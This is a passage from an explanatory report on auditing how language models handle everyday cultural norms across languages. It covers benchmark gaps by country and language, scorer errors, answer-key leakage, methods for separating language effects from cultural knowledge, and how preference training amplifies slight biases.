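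Scores can also differ widely between countries that share a language. GPT-4 scored 32 points lower on North Korea than on South Korea when asked about both in Korean. The model could read both sets of questions equally well, so most of this gap probably reflects missing knowledge, although the model's use of South Korean wording may have lowered its score on North Korea somewhat. The gap between Spain and Mexico was only 4 points.

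English no longer works better than the local language for at least one place. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, scored 68 percent on Azerbaijan in Azerbaijani and 62 percent in English. On Ethiopia, it still scored higher in English than in Amharic, 42 percent to 35. The 2024 figures are averages over many models, so they don't show how much any one model improved. But an auditor can't assume that English is still the better choice for a language because it was two years ago.

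### Thirteen places in two languages

The 2026 competition that extended BLEnD gives a fuller picture. Ousidhoum and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as a baseline, with a simple prompt asking for a short answer. On the new data it averaged 59.5 percent, the same as the best competing system. These are its scores for 13 places with questions in both a local language and English:

| Place | Local language | Score in local language | Score in English | Difference |
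|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Japanese | 66.4 | 54.0 | +12.4 |
| France | French | 78.6 | 67.4 | +11.2 |
| Saudi Arabia | Arabic | 61.4 | 54.4 | +7.0 |
| Egypt | Arabic | 64.6 | 58.2 | +6.4 |
| Taiwan | Mandarin | 63.4 | 57.4 | +6.0 |
| Bulgaria | Bulgarian | 60.2 | 57.0 | +3.2 |
| Philippines | Tagalog | 64.4 | 61.2 | +3.2 |
| Sweden | Swedish | 61.6 | 59.0 | +2.6 |
| Basque Country | Basque | 46.0 | 53.6 | −7.6 |
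| Ecuador | Spanish | 53.2 | 61.2 | −8.0 |
| Sri Lanka | Tamil | 38.6 | 47.4 | −8.8 |
| Morocco | Arabic | 31.2 | 43.4 | −12.2 |
| Ireland | Irish | 41.0 | 60.0 | −19.0 |

Changing the prompt's language moved a place's score by about 8 points on average, but some scores rose and others fell, so the differences average only −0.3 points. With 500 questions per place, chance could easily account for the three smallest differences but not for the largest ones.

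Each row keeps the respondents and their customs the same. In Ireland, native speakers of Irish answered the questions, and the team had their answers translated into English. GPT-4.1 matched 60 percent of the answers in English but only 41 percent in Irish, and a lack of knowledge about these people's lives can't explain the difference. It may have misread the Irish questions, worded its answers badly, or given good answers that the scorer missed. One competing team answered in English first and then translated its answers back. It scored 48.8 in Irish and 54.6 in Basque, higher than GPT-4.1 in both, which suggests that part of the loss comes from working in those languages. The team also used different models, so translation may not explain all of the improvement.

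GPT-4.1 scored 11 points lower on France when tested in English than in French, so an audit conducted only in English would have underrated it. The model may recall French habits more easily in French because most of its training text about them was in that language. Iranmanesh and colleagues cite a similar result for taarof, a Persian ritual of politeness, on which three models scored 25 to 33 points higher with Persian prompts than with English ones. But the English answer key could also explain the lower English score, since a translated list of answers may leave out wordings that an English speaker would naturally use.

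Ecuador is an odd case, because models usually handle Spanish well. The five highest-ranked teams all did better on Ecuador in Spanish than in English. GPT-4.1's 8-point loss therefore seems specific to that model or its prompt, and is poor evidence for a claim about Spanish or Ecuador.

### One language in several countries

Morocco's low score looks more systematic, since none of those five teams did better on Morocco in Arabic than in English. Ousidhoum and colleagues adapted the same Modern Standard Arabic questions for Morocco, Egypt and Saudi Arabia. GPT-4.1 scored 33 points lower on Morocco than on Egypt in Arabic but only 15 points lower in English, so the gap shrinks by more than half when the language changes.

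Trouble reading the questions can't easily explain this, because the Egyptian questions were in nearly the same Arabic. The answers are a more likely source, since Moroccans may have used everyday words from Moroccan Arabic, while the model replied in standard Arabic, which is very different. The 15-point gap that remains in English is better evidence of missing knowledge. The model also scored lower on Morocco than on Egypt in the English multiple-choice questions, 85 percent compared with 94.

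On questions in Tamil, GPT-4.1 scored 65.2 for Singapore but 38.6 for Sri Lanka. Weakness in Tamil alone can't explain this 27-point gap, though Tamil differs somewhat between the two countries.

The widest gap in English is between Singapore, at 85.2, and Morocco, at 43.4. Both sets of questions are in English, so the model should understand them about equally well. But the Singaporeans also answered in English, while the Moroccans' answers had to be translated. Only Singapore and Australia have English answer keys that came directly from respondents, and they have the two highest English scores. A Moroccan dish can have several English spellings, and a model gets no credit for using one that isn't in the answer key.

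This probably explains only part of Singapore's lead, because GPT-4.1 also did well on Singapore in Mandarin and Malay. The amount of English text about each country may matter too. Singaporeans write about their own lives in English far more than Moroccans do, and asking every question in English doesn't correct for that.

### One country in several languages

Within Singapore, GPT-4.1 scored 85.2 in English, 80.8 in Mandarin, 76.6 in Malay and 65.2 in Tamil. The 20-point gap between English and Tamil may not be due to language alone, because each language had its own respondents and Singapore's communities have different customs. Mandarin speakers might name the Lunar New Year as their main family holiday, Malay speakers Hari Raya, which marks the end of Ramadan, and Tamil speakers Deepavali, the Hindu festival of lights. GPT-4.1 may be less accurate about the lives of Tamil-speaking Singaporeans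 in any language. An English version of the Tamil speakers' questions and answers would help to check this, but the results don't include one.

Another competitor, a team called K-NLPers, had several models propose and debate answers, including models specific to a region or country. Its system scored 79.2 on the Tamil questions and 77.8 on the English ones. The Tamil questions are therefore not much harder to score well on than the English ones, and GPT-4.1's low mark comes from something it lacks. That could be skill in Tamil, knowledge of the community, or both, since the K-NLPers system may have been better at each.

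### Why multiple choice gives 93 percent and short answers give 60

GPT-4.1 averaged 92.7 percent on the competition's multiple-choice questions, which are all in English. On the short-answer questions, it averaged 59.4 percent in English and 59.6 percent in other languages, so its higher multiple-choice score must come mainly from the format, not the language.

Lucky guesses would raise a score of 60 percent only to 70 percent. The multiple-choice form leaves out questions without a typical answer and lets the model rule out foreign options. The model also doesn't lose marks for unusual wording or spelling, because it only has to give a letter. Checkers also flagged for removal any question with more than one correct option.

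The question format can change which country scores higher. In English, Australia scored 72 to Bulgaria's 57 on short answers, but 90 to Bulgaria's 99 on multiple choice. Across 11 of the new places, GPT-4.1's English scores on the two formats correlate at only about 0.47. In 2024, Myung and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 in English, using averages over many models. Averages are steadier than one model's scores, and the older set included places with much lower scores, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Still, the newer figures are a reason not to rank countries by a single model's results on one format.

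High multiple-choice scores also make differences look small. Bulgaria and Morocco are only 14 points apart, but the model got fewer than 1 in 100 questions wrong on Bulgaria and about 15 in 100 on Morocco.

### When the scorer misses a correct answer

Human checkers judged that the competition's word-matching scorer had rejected correct answers in Persian, lowering a Georgetown University team's result by 18 percentage points. Comparisons between countries would still be valid if the scorer missed equally many correct answers in every language. But if it lowered the English result by only 5 points, the 13-point difference would look like ignorance of Iran.

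A word matcher can fail in many ways on Persian text because writers can join or separate parts of a word, mix Persian and Arabic characters, and write a number in words or in more than one set of digits. Iranmanesh and colleagues, who include members of the same Georgetown team, built a scorer that first standardises these variations. It then converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and accepts an answer that is close enough to one in the key.

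On BLEnD's Persian questions, GPT-5 scored 73 percent with exact matching and 86 percent with the new scorer, which judges answers by meaning. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 79 percent and 86 percent. Exact matching made Claude look 6 points better than GPT-5 when the two were about equal, so it can distort comparisons between models as well as between countries.

The new scorer may accept too many wrong answers, though. It raised the score of Phi-4, a small model, from 25 to 73 percent, while GPT-5, acting as a judge, accepted only 23 percent of the same answers. A version of the scorer without the standardising step agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 95 percent of a sample of GPT-5's answers, but the annotators marked more than 85 percent of those answers correct, so a scorer that accepted everything would also have agreed with them most of the time. On the two other datasets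 in the study, the meaning-based score is exactly 5 points above the GPT-5 judge's for nearly every model. Independent scoring would be very unlikely to produce such a regular difference, so those results deserve little weight.

Ousidhoum and colleagues chose not to score answers by similarity of meaning because an answer can be close in meaning to the correct one and still be culturally wrong. Someone who has a croissant for breakfast is not having cake or bread, although software might treat these as close. Word matching, however, rejects some correct answers. Having local people check a sample in each language would show how common both errors are and whether they vary by country.

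### When the answers have leaked

The competition also reused BLEnD's original 16 places, whose answers were already public. *king001 at SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Jin, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scored between 94 and 100 percent on these places in every language, but averaged 59.5 percent on the new ones. The system looked up passages about the region and gave them to a language model, but better passages for the original places are unlikely to explain such a large jump. GPT-4.1 showed no comparable jump. On the original places, it scored 74 percent for China in Chinese and 35 percent for Ethiopia in Amharic, compared with 100 and 97.8 percent for Jin and colleagues' system.

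The weaknesses of word matching make the near-perfect scores more suspicious. The system scored 99.2 percent in Persian, a language in which the scorer often rejects correct answers. To score that high, it would have to know Iranian customs and also match the answer key's wording almost every time, which is easy only for a system that has had access to the key.

Developers may have trained the underlying models on the older questions, as Ousidhoum and colleagues thought plausible. Alternatively, the published answers may have been in the collection of documents that the system searched, in which case the model need not have memorised anything. We can't tell from the scores alone which happened.

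Either kind of leak would hide a gap between countries. Ethiopia in Amharic is less than 2 points behind the United States in this system's results, but 45 points behind in GPT-4.1's. The leaked answers wouldn't help an Ethiopian who asked something that BLEnD doesn't cover.

### Communities that no ranking includes

All these comparisons leave out people whose languages the tests don't cover. BLEnD covers 13 of the world's roughly 7,000 languages, and *Global PIQA* covers about a hundred. A missing language can't lower a model's average or appear at the bottom of a ranking, however badly the model handles it.

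In *Global PIQA*'s translated set, only four languages have a best score below 80 percent: Ekpeye, Idoma, Isoko and Urhobo, all from Nigeria. If their speakers had not joined the project, the lowest best score across languages would have been at least 80 percent instead of 33, and the models would have seemed to work fairly well in every tested language. BLEnD includes Nigeria only through Hausa speakers in the north, so its results don't cover these four communities.

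Which languages a benchmark covers depends partly on whom its organizers can reach. The *Global PIQA* team recruited researchers through online communities, grassroots language technology groups and personal contacts. For the competition, Ousidhoum and colleagues relied on a lead for each language, usually an academic proficient in English, who could find at least five native speakers. Communities with such contacts probably tend to have more text online than those without, although Ekpeye is an exception. The widest published gaps may therefore still understate how badly models serve the communities left out.

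Adding languages is not always an improvement. *Global PIQA* advises researchers to work with communities to decide whether and how they want their languages included. A hurried translation by someone outside the community would add a score to the table that nobody could interpret.

A country's score in a ranking may be based on a small part of its population. Both of Ireland's scores, including the one in English, come from the answers of native Irish speakers, who are a small minority there. An auditor can show this by reporting, next to each score, who the respondents were and what share of the country speaks their language.

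## How can an audit separate language from culture?

Suppose again that an auditor has scores of 80 for Northtown and 52 for Southtown, each from questions in the town's own language. To divide the 28-point gap between language and customs, it helps to write each score as a sum:

S(c, l) = μ + K(c) + L(l) + M(c, l) + ε.

Here S(c, l) is the model's score on questions about country c in language l, and μ is the average of all scores. The country effect, K(c), is how far scores on that country's customs lie above or below the average, whatever the language. The language effect, L(l), is how far scores in that language lie above or below the average, whatever the country. The interaction, M(c, l), is the extra gain or loss for a particular pairing, as when a model scores higher on French customs when asked in French. ε is noise from the limited number of questions and from answers that vary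 between attempts.

An auditor who tests every country in its own language sees only the sum of the country's effect (K), the language's effect (L) and the effect of how well the two match (M). Testing everything in English makes L the same for all countries, so it cancels out of comparisons, but M remains because English may suit some countries' customs better than others'. Testing one country in two languages cancels K but also leaves M. To estimate M, the auditor has to test at least two countries, each in both countries' languages.

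Suppose the auditor now asks about each town in the other town's language too.

| | In Northtown's language | In Southtown's language |
|---|---|---|
| About Northtown | 80 | 60 |
| About Southtown | 62 | 52 |

Switching to Southtown's language lowers the score by 20 points on Northtown's customs and 10 on Southtown's, an average of 15. Switching to Southtown's customs lowers it by 18 points in Northtown's language and 8 in Southtown's, an average of 13. The two averages add up to the 28 points. The interaction is the difference between the two language drops, 20 − 10 = 10. Because of it, scores average 66 when the customs and language belong to the same town and 61 when they don't.

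Even with all four scores, K combines knowledge with anything else that differs by country, such as harder questions or a stricter answer key. The Singapore scores from the BLEnD competition had this problem because each language had its own respondents.

### Asking about one country in another's language

In *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models*, Ying, Tang and colleagues (2025) built six tables of this kind from BLEnD. Each table paired the United States with China, Spain, Indonesia, South Korea, Iran or West Java. BLEnD's questions about the United States are only in English, so the team used GPT-4o to translate them and their answers into the other six languages. Reviewers gave full marks to about 98 percent of the sampled translations.

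On average, eight models scored 8.8 points higher on questions about China when asked in Chinese rather than English, and 15.7 points higher on questions about Indonesia when asked in Indonesian. On questions about Iran, they scored about 1 point lower in Persian, partly because one model, Bloomz-7B, had little or no training in Persian. On questions about the United States, models did best in English.

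General skill in each language can't explain this pattern. Llama-3-8B, for example, solved 77 percent of a set of maths problems in English but 60 percent in Chinese. If models are usually stronger in English and still do better on questions about China in Chinese, the interaction between language and culture must outweigh English's general advantage.

However, the answer keys could also create what looks like an interaction between language and country. When the two match, the scorer compares the model's reply with answers that local people gave in that language. When they don't match, it uses translated answers, which may omit natural wordings and so lower the score. Checking the translations for accuracy doesn't solve this, because an accurate list can still be incomplete. Bilingual people could judge the replies by meaning to show how much of the advantage for matched pairs is real.

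The comparison within Spanish is more reliable. Seven of the eight models scored higher on questions about the United States than on questions about Spain when both sets were in Spanish, with averages of 73 and 68. Poor Spanish would affect both sets, and the translated answer key put the American questions, which still scored higher, at a disadvantage. The gap was only 1 point for Claude 3.5 Sonnet but nearly 16 for Llama-3-8B.

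Ying and colleagues also recorded which neurons in each layer of two of the smaller models were most active for each question. They then calculated the share of these neurons that were among the most active in the local language but not in English. Where a model did better in the local language, this share was usually higher for questions about the local culture than for questions about the United States, though Spanish was an exception. This fits the idea that a model stores some local knowledge where it is easier to access in the local language. But this is only a correlation, because the team did not switch off those neurons to see whether the advantage disappeared.

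### Two versions of one scenario

A cheaper design holds the country fixed and changes only the language. To build the benchmark in *Macaron* (Elsetohy, Hadhoud and colleagues, 2026), native speakers from 20 countries filled in 100 templates with local content. One template is a question about which action is taboo in a given situation, and another is about how many of four gifts would suit a friend's wedding. Each writer wrote the question and its four options in English, then translated them into the local language. The wrong options had to be plausible within the same culture, so that a model could not rule out whatever looked foreign.

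This produced 1,977 pairs of questions. Three other native speakers per country answered the local versions, and all three chose the same option 91 percent of the time on average, so most translations were clear. The team then tested 21 models, counting a model twice if it could run both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

| Models | English | Local language | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
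| Closed, with reasoning | 82.4 | 81.1 | −1.3 |
| Closed, without reasoning | 78.1 | 75.8 | −2.3 |
| Open-weight | 60.4 | 53.6 | −6.8 |

The top row averages only three Google models, whose differences were −0.4, +0.8 and −4.2. Among open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, the smallest lost most. InternLM3-8B dropped by nearly 14 points. The losses were largest for Amharic, Yoruba, Zulu and several Arabic dialects, while China was almost the only country where models did slightly better in the local language.

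Since both versions describe the same scenario, the effect of country cancels out, and the difference in scores reflects only the effect of language and its interaction with country. A difference near zero may therefore result from two larger effects that offset each other, if a model reads Greek a little worse than English but recalls Greek customs better in Greek. *Macaron* can't separate these effects because it has no questions about Greece in Zulu or about South Africa in Greek. Its English version also came first, unlike BLEnD's, so an awkward translation lowers the score in the local language.

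Weak models can also show little difference between languages because they are guessing in both. Elsetohy and colleagues turned each scenario into a true statement and a false one. Aya-23-8B scored 4.6 points lower in the local language on multiple choice, but on these statements it scored 50 percent in both languages, which is what guessing would give. Open-weight models judged both statements in a pair correctly only 18 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent expected from tossing a coin, so they must often have given both statements the same verdict. An auditor should conclude that language makes no difference only where scores are well above chance.

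The scores also depend on reasoning. The wedding-gift template was among the hardest, with an average score of 38 percent, and all five of the hardest templates were "how many" questions. A model can identify the suitable gifts and still miscount them. Both versions require the same counting, so these errors should mostly cancel out when the languages are compared, but the low score is poor evidence that models lack knowledge of wedding customs.

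### Neutral questions as a baseline

If an auditor has no questions about one country written in another country's language, they could instead estimate the effect of language from questions that need no local knowledge, and subtract it. Someone would have to decide which questions need no local knowledge.

*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) sorts some of the questions in MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions in 57 subjects, by whether they depend on cultural knowledge. The team asked 200 annotators to review 2,850 questions and mark any that required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect. The annotators marked 28 percent, which the team labeled culturally sensitive, and the team labeled the rest culturally agnostic (neutral). The team also released the whole test in 42 languages, with human translations or corrections for many of them.

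The neutral questions are a useful baseline, but the cultural ones are a poor measure of local knowledge. Of the cultural labels, 86.5 percent referred to Western culture, and about three quarters of those were for the United States. An auditor who compared the two sets in Yoruba would mostly learn how well a model answers questions about the United States in that language.

The two sets also cover different subjects. Annotators marked 68 percent of the humanities questions as cultural but only 3 percent of those in science, technology and mathematics. Large open models scored 67 percent on the cultural set and 62 percent on the neutral one. Singh and colleagues think this is probably because the neutral set has more of the difficult science and medicine questions. In a smaller version with 200 questions of each kind, models did better on the neutral ones.

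### A subtraction with invented scores

Suppose an auditor has better questions, and the cultural ones cover each country's own customs. The auditor tests a model on Country X in X's language and on the United States in English.

| | Cultural questions | Neutral questions |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 80 | 85 |
| Country X | 50 | 60 |
| Gap | 30 | 25 |

The raw gap is 30 points on cultural questions and 25 points on neutral ones. If customs don't matter for the neutral questions, the gap there must come from language. Subtracting it leaves 5 points, which the auditor might attribute to weaker knowledge of X's customs.

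This assumes that language lowers scores equally on both kinds of question. It might lower them more on cultural questions, because these contain the names of dishes and ceremonies, polite forms of address, and dialect words that a model has rarely seen. If language lowered those scores by 35 points, X's customs would account for −5 points, meaning the model would know them slightly better than American ones. Or language might lower scores less on cultural questions, because the local language helps the model recall local habits. If it lowered them by only 15 points, X's customs would account for the other 15.

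Language could affect both kinds of question "equally" in several senses. It could lower both scores by the same number of points, or remove the same share of right answers from each, as it would if the model misread a fixed fraction of the questions. It could also lower the log-odds of both scores by the same amount. The log-odds of a score p is ln(p / (1 − p)), so a step from 50 to 60 percent is smaller on this scale than one from 85 to 95.

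| What language takes from both kinds of question | Expected cultural score for X | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| The same number of points | 55 | 5 |
| The same share of right answers | 56.5 | 6.5 |
| The same amount of log-odds | 51.4 | 1.4 |

The remainder varies by a factor of more than four, and the scores don't show which version is right. With 500 questions for each of the four scores, a 5-point remainder also has a standard error of about 4 points, so its 95 percent interval runs from about −3 to 13. The auditor would need over 1,200 questions per score to distinguish that remainder from zero. This subtraction can show that language could explain most of a 30-point gap, but it can't establish a small difference in knowledge.

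### Comparing languages for the same customs

*The Masked Advantage* uses subtraction to answer a different question: whether a model reaches knowledge of a country's culture more easily in the local language or in English. It takes neutral questions from Global-MMLU and cultural ones mostly from regional exams, and asks each set in both languages. Then

KnowledgeGap = LocalGap − GlobalGap,

where LocalGap is the model's ability in the local language minus its ability in English on cultural questions, and GlobalGap is the same difference on neutral ones.

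The paper doesn't subtract percentages, because the two sets differ in difficulty. It uses the Rasch model, the simplest form of item response theory, a method from educational testing. The chance of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

where θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty. Both are in log-odds. If a question is equally hard in both languages, b cancels when the auditor compares them.

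For Telugu and Nepali, the languages with the fewest resources in the study, GlobalGap averaged −1.22 and LocalGap −0.27, so KnowledgeGap was 0.95. If a model answered a question correctly half the time in English, its chance of answering correctly in the local language would fall to 23 percent for a neutral question but only to 43 percent for one about local culture. KnowledgeGap was positive for 98 percent of model-language pairs.

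Translation may explain part of this. The neutral questions were written in English and the cultural ones in the local language. Translation errors therefore lower local-language scores on neutral questions and English scores on cultural ones, and both increase KnowledgeGap. Native speakers rejected poor translations of the cultural questions, which should reduce the problem but may not remove it. Comparing models gives better evidence, because all were tested on the same translations. Models built in China, the United Arab Emirates and France had larger knowledge gaps in their home language than other models did.

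A positive KnowledgeGap also doesn't show how much a model knows. If the model has never learned a custom, it will fail the question in both languages, and the two failures will cancel out. The design therefore can't establish the paper's conclusion that poor command of the language largely explains weak local scores. It supports only the narrower claim that models do better on local culture in the local language than their general skill in that language would predict.

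### Does a question stay equally hard in translation?

The subtraction works best if translation changes the difficulty of every question by about the same amount. Educational testers check this by looking for differential item functioning, which occurs when people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of getting a question right. When the groups take the test in different languages, the check shows whether translation added more difficulty to one question than to the others.

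Suppose most questions are 0.5 log-odds harder in Southtown's language than in Northtown's, but a question about dinner guests is 1.7 log-odds harder. If a model has a 50 percent chance of answering each question correctly in Northtown's language, its chance in Southtown's is 38 percent on most questions and 15 percent on the dinner question. The general shift of 0.5 is the language effect, and the other 1.2 is specific to the dinner question. The translator may have picked a word for "guest" that means a paying customer.

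In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) ran this check on about 100 open models, using school maths problems in 11 languages and Global-MMLU questions in seven. They first estimated how hard each question was in each language. Then they took the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking changed least across languages and used these anchors to align each language's difficulty scale with the English one. Finally, they tested whether each remaining question was still harder or easier than in English.

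On average, 48 percent of the maths problems and 32 percent of the Global-MMLU questions had shifted significantly. Across all the questions, the chance of a right answer typically changed by about 22 percentage points. Swahili had the most shifted questions on Global-MMLU, at 69 percent, and tied with Telugu for the most on the maths problems, at 63 percent.

*The Masked Advantage* takes its neutral questions from the same benchmark and uses a Rasch model that assumes a question is equally difficult in every language, which these shifts contradict. Subtraction can still work if translation makes some questions harder and others easier, because the changes may average out over a few hundred questions. But a shift in one direction among cultural questions alone would bias the result. Dhar and colleagues didn't compare cultural questions with neutral ones, but they found that difficulty was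 more stable in science and medicine than in other subjects, which tend to have more cultural content. Their models all had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger models may cope better with clumsy translations.

An auditor using this check on everyday norms needs neutral questions as anchors. If every question were about Southtown and all of them became easier in Southtown's language, the check would register a general language effect and flag nothing.

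The auditor must also find out why a question shifted. Dhar and colleagues suggest retranslating or removing faulty questions, which makes sense for maths. But a question about dinner guests may become easier in Southtown's language because the model retrieves the custom more reliably in that language. Removing the question would discard a result about culture, so bilingual readers should check flagged questions before anyone drops them.

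### Does better Danish bring a model closer to Danes?

If language were the only obstacle, models that are better at a language should also reflect its speakers better. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, tested this for values in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. They asked models to imagine a researcher interviewing ten citizens on a topic such as divorce or trust in the press, and to summarise each person's opinion. The prompts named no country, so the language was the only hint of where the citizens lived. The results therefore concern the models' defaults more than their knowledge.

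For each topic, the team calculated the share of imagined citizens who were in favor. Their measure of alignment is the rank correlation between these shares and the real ones from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. They then fitted a regression, which in simplified form is

alignment = a(model) + 0.62 × consistency + b(family, language) × language ability + noise.

Here a(model) is a starting level for each model, and language ability is its average score on standard tests in that language. Consistency is the correlation between a model's own shares when the team repeated a topic with different wording. The coefficient b shows how alignment changes with language ability, separately for each language and each of two families of models. These are the values for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o:

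| Language | Coefficient b | Probability of so strong a result by chance |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.11 | 4% |
| Portuguese | 0.089 | 10% |
| Danish | 0.009 | 89% |
| Dutch | −0.19 | 0.4% |

Among the OpenAI models, language ability had a clear positive link with alignment only in English, and in Dutch the link was negative. In Google's Gemma 2 family, the link was positive and significant in all four languages. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that language ability may help only up to a threshold. The test scores are compatible with this, since the Gemma models score from about 40 to 65 in Dutch and the OpenAI models from about 60 to 72. But each coefficient is based on only three models. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o have almost the same average in Dutch, so the negative coefficient depends mostly on how GPT-3.5 Turbo differs from them. That is too little evidence to conclude that improving a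 model's Dutch makes it less aligned with Dutch culture.

Consistency was the strongest predictor, partly because random variation weakens any correlation. The observed correlation is roughly the underlying one multiplied by the square root of the measure's consistency. If a model's underlying opinions correlate at 0.5 with those of Danes, an auditor would observe about 0.4 when the model's consistency is 0.64, but only 0.2 when it is 0.16. Of two models that lean equally towards Danish opinion, the more consistent one would therefore look more Danish. It would also look more American if its opinions resembled Americans' at all. Models were less consistent outside English, so an auditor should ask each question many times before comparing alignment across languages.

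Controlling for consistency can also hide a benefit of language skill. A model with poor Danish may answer inconsistently because it misreads the questions, and better Danish would make its answers more consistent and so closer to Danish opinion. The regression attributes that improvement to consistency. The Danish coefficient of 0.009 therefore means that language ability adds almost nothing beyond any effect it has through consistency.

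### When removing language removes culture

Every adjustment in this section has the same problem. Language affects an answer through how well the model reads and writes and through which customs it recalls or assumes. An auditor may want to remove the first effect but measure the second, and a single correction for language removes both.

In *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) show that the language of a request can strongly influence the culture reflected in the answer. They wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, business and education, with no cultural details, and put them to five models in English, Hindi, Chinese, Swahili, Hebrew and Brazilian Portuguese. After translating all the answers into English, they had another model assign each one to one of six cultures, such as Western, Indian and Chinese. It matched most answers to a culture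 associated with the original language. The list had no neutral category, so the model may have found culture in answers that contained very little.

Names and turns of phrase can also reveal the original language. *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026) reports that texts from different languages became harder to tell apart after they were translated and their names were masked. Some apparent cultural grounding is therefore only wording. But masking can also remove substance. If a model recommends a savings scheme that exists only in India, masking the scheme's name removes the useful part of the advice.

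Jain and Chopra also translated more than 750 factual questions from CulturalBench and gave them to one model, Qwen3-14B. Its accuracy on each country's questions varied more when they changed the language than when they added random strings to the prompts. The differences between languages are therefore unlikely to reflect only sensitivity to small changes in the prompt, but poor command of some languages could have caused much of them.

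Whether to adjust for language depends on what the auditor wants to know. To measure how well an assistant serves people in Southtown, the auditor should use the unadjusted score in the language those people use, because someone who gets the wrong arrival time isn't helped by the fact that the model would have been right in another language. For the same reason, a city where many residents write in a second language should have scores in both languages.

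An audit also needs to report defaults separately for each language. Suppose a model says "come at nine" in Southtown's language and "come at eight" in Northtown's. Averaging the two would produce an answer no user receives, and translating every question into Northtown's language would make the model seem to ignore Southtown. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) adds a sentence such as "I am from India" to a prompt in English and to the same prompt in the local language. An auditor can use this comparison to find out how much the language matters once the user has named a country. The paper treats advice that follows the country label regardless of language as a kind of sycophancy, but users asking about everyday norms often want advice that follows the label.

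Adjustment is appropriate when an audit is testing what a model knows. An auditor could give credit for a custom if the model describes it correctly in either language, as long as guessing is unlikely to succeed. With short answers, this avoids the assumptions behind subtraction and doesn't penalise a model for describing some customs correctly only in the local language.

Separating language from culture also makes sense when a developer has to decide what to fix. In the table for the two towns, the model scores 52 on questions about Southtown in Southtown's language and 62 in Northtown's. Better language skills, or a good translator placed in front of the model, might therefore recover about 10 of the 28 points. The other 18 points are the gap between the two towns' scores when the questions are in the same language. Better translation wouldn't close that gap, so the developer would need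 to check the questions and answer keys, and then teach the model more about Southtown.

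## Does preference training change whose norms a model reflects?

A developer who finds that an assistant's answers default to Northtown's customs will want to know which part of its training to change. Preference training, which rewards the answers that judges prefer, is an obvious candidate. To check, an auditor has to ask the same questions of several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved after each training stage.

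Suppose the checkpoints give these results.

| Checkpoint | Says "come at eight" when no town is named | Gives the right time when asked about Southtown |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 70% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 75% | 72% |
| After preference training | 80% | 71% |

The share of answers that fit Northtown rises by 30 points between the base model and the finished assistant. Supervised fine-tuning accounts for 25 of those points, but an auditor who had only the first and last versions might attribute them to preference training. Answers about Southtown hardly change, so training changed the model's default but not its knowledge.

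Even with a full set of checkpoints, the sample questions and answers that keep base models on task may influence their results. Each stage also introduces a new method and new data, so either could be the cause if the default shifted sharply during preference training. To separate their effects, researchers have to train several copies of one checkpoint, changing only the method or only the data each time.

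### An early comparison across stages

In 2024, Ryan and colleagues compared nine models built on Llama 2 and Mistral. Using 245 questions from international opinion surveys, they measured how closely each model's spread of answers matched that of people in each of seven countries. The Llama 2 base model was 0.3 percentage points closer to American opinion than to Jordanian opinion, and the finished Llama 2 Chat was 4.5 points closer. The American lead over China grew from 1.4 to 3.1 points. The base model was 2.5 points closer to Nigeria than to the United States, but the chat model was 3.5 points closer to the United States. All the models showed this switch from Nigeria to the United States. The comparisons with Germany and Australia did not change significantly.

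These shifts in opinions are small, and the Llama 2 figures can't be assigned to a training stage because the middle checkpoint is missing. Another of the team's tests is more informative about stages. Models read transcripts of a game in which one player gives hints about a secret word, then tried to guess the word. Supervised fine-tuning raised one Mistral model's accuracy by 29 points on games between American speakers, 20 for Nigerian speakers and 15 for Indian speakers. Preference training changed the scores much less, so most of the gap between varieties of English had appeared before that stage.

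Post-training also improved models' skills in several other languages, even though the developers mostly wanted English assistants. Tülu 2, built on Llama 2, got better at reading comprehension in all nine languages tested. About 13 percent of its supervised examples were not in English. Only 71 were in Bengali, and all four finished assistants got worse in Bengali on a separate question-answering test. So a tuned model that describes Korean customs better than its base version when asked in Korean may only have become better at Korean.

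Ryan and colleagues also examined the preference training of one model, Starling. They gave its reward model 554 questions, such as which country has the best flag, filled in the names of 181 countries as answers, and ranked the countries by score. The ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with how favorably Americans rated countries in a 2017 Gallup poll, and 0.85 with a 2023 poll. But the assistant trained with this reward model did not adopt that ranking, and its own stayed close to those of other Mistral models.

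Ryan and colleagues suggest that questions like these were missing from the preference training, and that the reward model's preferences among countries therefore never affected the assistant. Their test may also have missed some influence. They ranked countries for the assistant by how predictable each sentence was to it, which probably depends partly on how often a country's name appears in text. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a reward model's preferences as evidence of an assistant's.

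### How a small majority becomes a large one

When the rewards do bear on a question, preference training can greatly exaggerate a slight lean. It usually tries to raise an answer's reward while penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard formula for the best compromise between the two:

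π\*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) exp(β r(x, y)) / Σ_y′ π₀(y′ | x) exp(β r(x, y′)).

π₀(y | x) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, π\*(y | x) is the probability of that answer after training, and r(x, y) is the answer's reward. β is the strength of training, and a larger β means a weaker penalty for departing from the starting model. The sum in the denominator runs over all possible answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

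Suppose a model is equally likely to answer "come at eight" and "come at nine", and the reward for "eight" is 0.2 higher. If β is 10, training multiplies the odds of "eight" by e^(10 × 0.2) = e², or about 7.4. The model then says "eight" about 88 percent of the time and "nine" about 12 percent.

A very slight majority of judges can produce a reward gap of 0.2. Reward models usually learn from comparisons by assuming that the chance of a judge preferring answer A to answer B is

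1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

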